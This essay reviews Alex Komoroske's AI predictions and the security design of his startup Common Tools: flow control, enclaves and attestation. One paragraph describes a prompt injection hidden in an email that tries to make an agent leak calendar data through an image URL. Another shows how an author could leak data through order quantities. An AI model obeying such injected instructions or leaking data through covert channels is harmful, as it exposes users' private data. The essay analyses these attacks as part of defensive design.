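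Komoroske's remarks about the AI industry have a mixed record. In *Bits and Bobs 1/12/26*, Komoroske (2026) wrote that LLMs "haven't seen significant traction in enterprise yet". Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026) that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue reached $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The report's growth rates imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, when Komoroske wrote this. Some of that revenue came from consumers, but the total is hard to reconcile with a lack of significant traction among businesses.

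Businesses' use of AI, and their results from it, have grown less than AI companies' revenue. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of US businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. Komoroske was wrong about how much AI companies could sell, but his older point that organisations struggle to benefit from LLMs looks more accurate.

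He also wrote on 19 January that the raw quality of models was "clearly plateauing", and that most further progress would come from scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and instructions. This view has held up poorly. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd recalled predicting that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Better scaffolding may explain some of the gain, but probably not all of it.

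His February 2025 forecast that OpenAI would probably "AOL themselves" is harder to judge. AOL introduced millions of Americans to the internet through a closed service and then lost out to the open web. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), so it has not started to decline. But Komoroske expects such cycles to take a couple of decades, and AOL also looked strong for years.

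Komoroske's prediction, made the same month, that models would become a commodity has better support. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) describes a congressional report on American companies adopting Chinese models that anyone can download. The companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, chose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. The report describes the trend as a security risk, but Komoroske's remedy depends on models being interchangeable in this way.

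## What is Common Tools, and what is Komoroske's role now?

Common Tools is a startup that aims to let people run strangers' software on their private data without having to trust the strangers. Komoroske co-founded it, and the latest clearly dated confirmation that he is its chief executive is from 9 September 2025, when he gave the talk *Why Centralized AI is Not Our Inevitable Future* and signed the slides "CEO, Common Tools". A post to his mailing list, *komoroske-updates*, links to a copy on the company's website.

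The biography under one of Komoroske's essays on Every still lists that title. The page was updated in July 2026, but the essay dates from July 2025, and the biography may be just as old. There is no clear confirmation from autumn 2026, and no sign that the company has changed its name or leader.

The founding date is uncertain too. Komoroske had left Stripe by mid-2024 to start something new. In October 2024 he was co-founding a startup that public descriptions didn't name, and by 2025 he was openly discussing Common Tools. It isn't clear who invested in the company or how much it has raised. He told Dan Shipper in a 2025 interview (Every's *Transcript*) that it is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public purpose.

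Komoroske described the product as "a fabric for your digital life", and admitted that people think he is being coy. He finds chatbots good for starting a task but bad for long ones, because everything gets lost in a growing pile of messages. In the system he wants to build, a person and an LLM would work on the same material, each adding notes, connections or small pieces of software.

### What the same-origin policy costs

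Komoroske thinks the same-origin policy, which stops code from one website reading another's data, is a good way to make unfamiliar links safe to click. But he objects that once someone gives a site their data, the policy does nothing to stop that site from misusing it or sending it elsewhere.

In *Why Aggregators Ate the Internet*, Komoroske (2025) describes an "iron triangle" of untrusted code, sensitive data and network access. A system can safely allow any two of these, but a program with all three could read someone's bank password and send it to a thief. The web lets people run unfamiliar code that can use the network, but that code can access only the data they give it. App stores let apps use private data and the network, but a company such as Apple must approve the code first. A program with no network access could safely read everything, but it couldn't order groceries online.

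These limits help companies that already have a lot of data. Komoroske imagines a startup and Google Calendar offering similar scheduling features. Most people would choose Google, because it already has their appointments and they don't know how well the startup would protect that data. Bits and Bobs' *The same origin model is too coarse* (2024) adds that moving data between services is difficult enough that people gradually drop the steps that require it, until everything is in one place.

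The company that ends up with the data may have little interest in unusual needs. Komoroske joked that if he pitched a feature for 50,000 people to a Google team, the team would say it wouldn't build it even for 50 million.

LLMs make it much cheaper for someone else to build that feature. In his notes of 19 January 2026, Komoroske guessed that about 80% of all code does the dull work of moving data between formats, which LLMs do well. But cheap software is harder to trust, because the author could now be anyone, whereas when code was expensive the author was usually a business with a reputation to lose. A week earlier, Komoroske had estimated that a motivated amateur's software can reach only the two to five people who know the author well enough to trust it. He wondered what would happen if it could reach 100 or 1,000.

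### Is the policy really to blame?

The essay calls the same-origin policy a "bug" and traces nearly every frustration with modern technology to it. Mike Masnick, who later helped draft the Resonant Computing Manifesto, largely agreed in Techdirt's *How One 1990s Browser Decision Created Big Tech's Data Monopolies*. He had been complaining for almost two decades about having to upload the same data to one service after another.

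Some Techdirt readers were less convinced. Mark Murphy, who writes books on Android development, pointed out that the policy is a rule for browsers and that phone apps have other ways to exchange data. Another reader traced the separation of Android apps to Unix, an operating system much older than the web that protected users of a shared computer from one another. Android reused this protection by giving each app its own user account.

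Komoroske praises the desktop file system for letting several programs work on the same data. The most damaging objection to this argument was that Windows programs could read one another's files but often couldn't make sense of them, because developers had little reason to support a competitor's format. LLMs can partly solve this problem by writing the missing converters, but they can't make a company hand over data it would rather keep.

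The essay also exaggerates when it describes websites as worlds that "can never intersect". Komoroske told Shipper that many startups start by asking new users to connect their Gmail accounts. He is right to make the narrower complaint that users who do this have to trust the startup with their data indefinitely, even if they only wanted help with one task.

### How the design would work

Komoroske calls his alternative contextual flow control. According to Bits and Bobs' *New laws of physics for software* (2024), it combines two older ideas. One is contextual integrity, the scholar Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, which holds that data should be used in ways that fit the setting where people shared it. The other is information flow control, a roughly 50-year-old mathematical method for tracking where information goes as software processes it.

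Komoroske told Shipper that the design was "still very fuzzy", so this example fills some gaps with how information flow control usually works. Suppose a family uses a calendar by one developer and a shopping list by another. A stranger has written a planner that reads both, works out who will be home for dinner each night, and orders the food.

The family's data would carry rules about its use. Komoroske's examples include photos that software may analyse but never transmit, and emails that it may read but not forward. The family might have one rule that stops anything from the calendar leaving their system, and another that allows the supermarket to see the shopping list.

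The planner would consist of separate modules so that the system could track the data passing between them. One module counts the people at dinner, another adjusts the quantities, and a third sends the order. The count comes from the calendar, so the calendar's rule applies to the count and to the amount of fish calculated from it. The system would therefore block the order, even though the planner's author meant no harm.

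The family can't get any dinner without an exception that lets the supermarket see quantities but not names, times or places. If the planner's author has hidden code that sends the whole calendar to another server, the exception doesn't cover that transfer and the planner still fails the check.

Komoroske compares this to type checking, in which a compiler rejects a program that, for example, adds a date to a name. An LLM could read the error message and keep changing the planner until it passed. *Bits and Bobs 11/24/25* (Komoroske, 2025) describes the general approach as "Trusting not the code but the data".

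Once the planner passed, it would run in the cloud inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the data centre's staff can't read it. Komoroske likes the idea of keeping data on people's own devices, but thinks it is inconvenient when a laptop is off and that several devices are hard to keep in sync.

The enclave would run an open-source program that enforces the family's rules. In a process called remote attestation, the hardware would then produce a signed statement containing a digital fingerprint of the software that had started. Anyone could compare that fingerprint with the published code's to check that nobody had altered the software. Komoroske doesn't expect most people to do the check themselves. They might ask a technical friend, who might rely on someone who had audited the code.

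The design could also limit prompt injection. An attacker might hide instructions in an email telling the planner's LLM to display a cat picture from the attacker's website, with the family's appointments included in the web address. Even if the LLM complied, the system would block the request because it contained calendar data.

Controlling where data goes doesn't stop an AI agent from doing something foolish with a service it is allowed to use. Komoroske recalled a journalist who asked ChatGPT's agent to find cheap eggs and half an hour later received a delivery of very expensive ones. The planner could make the same mistake without breaking any rule about the calendar.

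### What users would still have to trust

Remote attestation shows which software started, but not whether it has bugs. A Techdirt reader added that someone with physical access to a computer can bypass its protections by interfering with its power supply, and that Intel's enclave technology, SGX, has had many security flaws. The reader also worried that a few companies would control the keys needed to run enclave software, replacing one set of gatekeepers with another.

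Masnick was cautious for a related reason. The writer Cory Doctorow has long warned that companies can use such hardware to control what people do with their own computers. Masnick thought Komoroske's version was different because users would set the rules, but that difference depends on whether they actually do.

In January 2026 Komoroske criticised "security nihilists", who reject any protection that isn't perfect. His criticism is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses enclaves altogether, since even a flawed enclave may protect data better than a startup's promise. But it doesn't show that enclaves make it safe to run a hostile stranger's code.

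The family's exception for quantities creates another risk. If a dishonest author could see the orders, the planner could use them as a code. An order of ten items, with eight possible quantities of each, can carry about a billion different messages, enough for a nine-digit number. The family could reduce this risk by approving each order, which would mean more work, or by having trusted software calculate the quantities, which would mean more code to trust.

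The planner might also get recipes from a commercial LLM. Unless that model ran in an enclave too, the family would have to decide what the model's provider could see. Komoroske treats small groups such as families, which he calls "cozy communities", as the basic unit that software should serve. This makes sense for a shared calendar, but family members don't always agree, and he doesn't explain who would set the rule for a teenager's doctor's appointment.

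### Three levels of security

In his notes of 12 January 2026, Komoroske divided systems into three levels by how hard they are to attack. The table applies these levels to the family planner.

| Level | What protects the family | Whose planner could they run? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to attack | Very little, so even an honest mistake could expose or delete the calendar | One they wrote or checked themselves |
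| Attackable only with intent | Barriers that prevent most accidents, perhaps with a review of the code | One from a friend or a trusted reviewer |
| Hard even for a malicious user | Rules that the system enforces whatever the author wants | One from a stranger |

Komoroske put Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at the level that is easiest to attack, and warned people not to use it to run code from anyone who might want to harm them. Common Tools has to reach the level that is hardest to attack to do what it promises, because anyone could have written the planner. He called this level "the gold standard" and said it takes time to get there.

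A less secure version could still be useful. Komoroske thinks people who already trust one another may reasonably accept some danger if the software helps them enough. He also suggested that an app store could serve as temporary scaffolding. Common Tools could start with friends sharing software, or with reviewed programs, and open up to strangers later, though it would be hard to know when that was safe.

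### What Common Tools has released

Common Tools has published some of its code on GitHub. Playbooks' *commontoolsinc skills* lists 12 "skills" from the company's repository. These are sets of instructions for AI coding agents that help developers build, test and debug small programs the company calls patterns. Komoroske also uses the word in his notes, where he says a "pattern graph" can include behaviour and a user interface as well as data.

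One skill, pattern-critic, has an agent check a pattern's code against the project's written rules. skills.sh's *pattern-critic* (2026) first recorded it on 21 January 2026 and shows 54 installations and 37 GitHub stars, which are roughly like bookmarks. Developers can try at least part of the system, but few seem to have done so. The skills mostly deal with making patterns work, so they offer little evidence that the privacy protections work. There is no sign of a launch for ordinary users or of an independent security test.

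In the same January notes, Komoroske wrote that "All vibecoded software today is a toy", referring to software that people make by telling an LLM what they want. He thought the first such program that someone came to depend on in their life would change the world. Calling all of it a toy was probably too sweeping even then. Later in the notes, he quoted someone who had used a Claude Code skill to cancel subscriptions costing $27,000 a year, though that was a single job rather than something to rely on every day.

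He advised building a very basic shopping list that fits into people's lives instead of a perfect one that stands alone. Nothing public since then shows that Common Tools has made software families depend on in this way.
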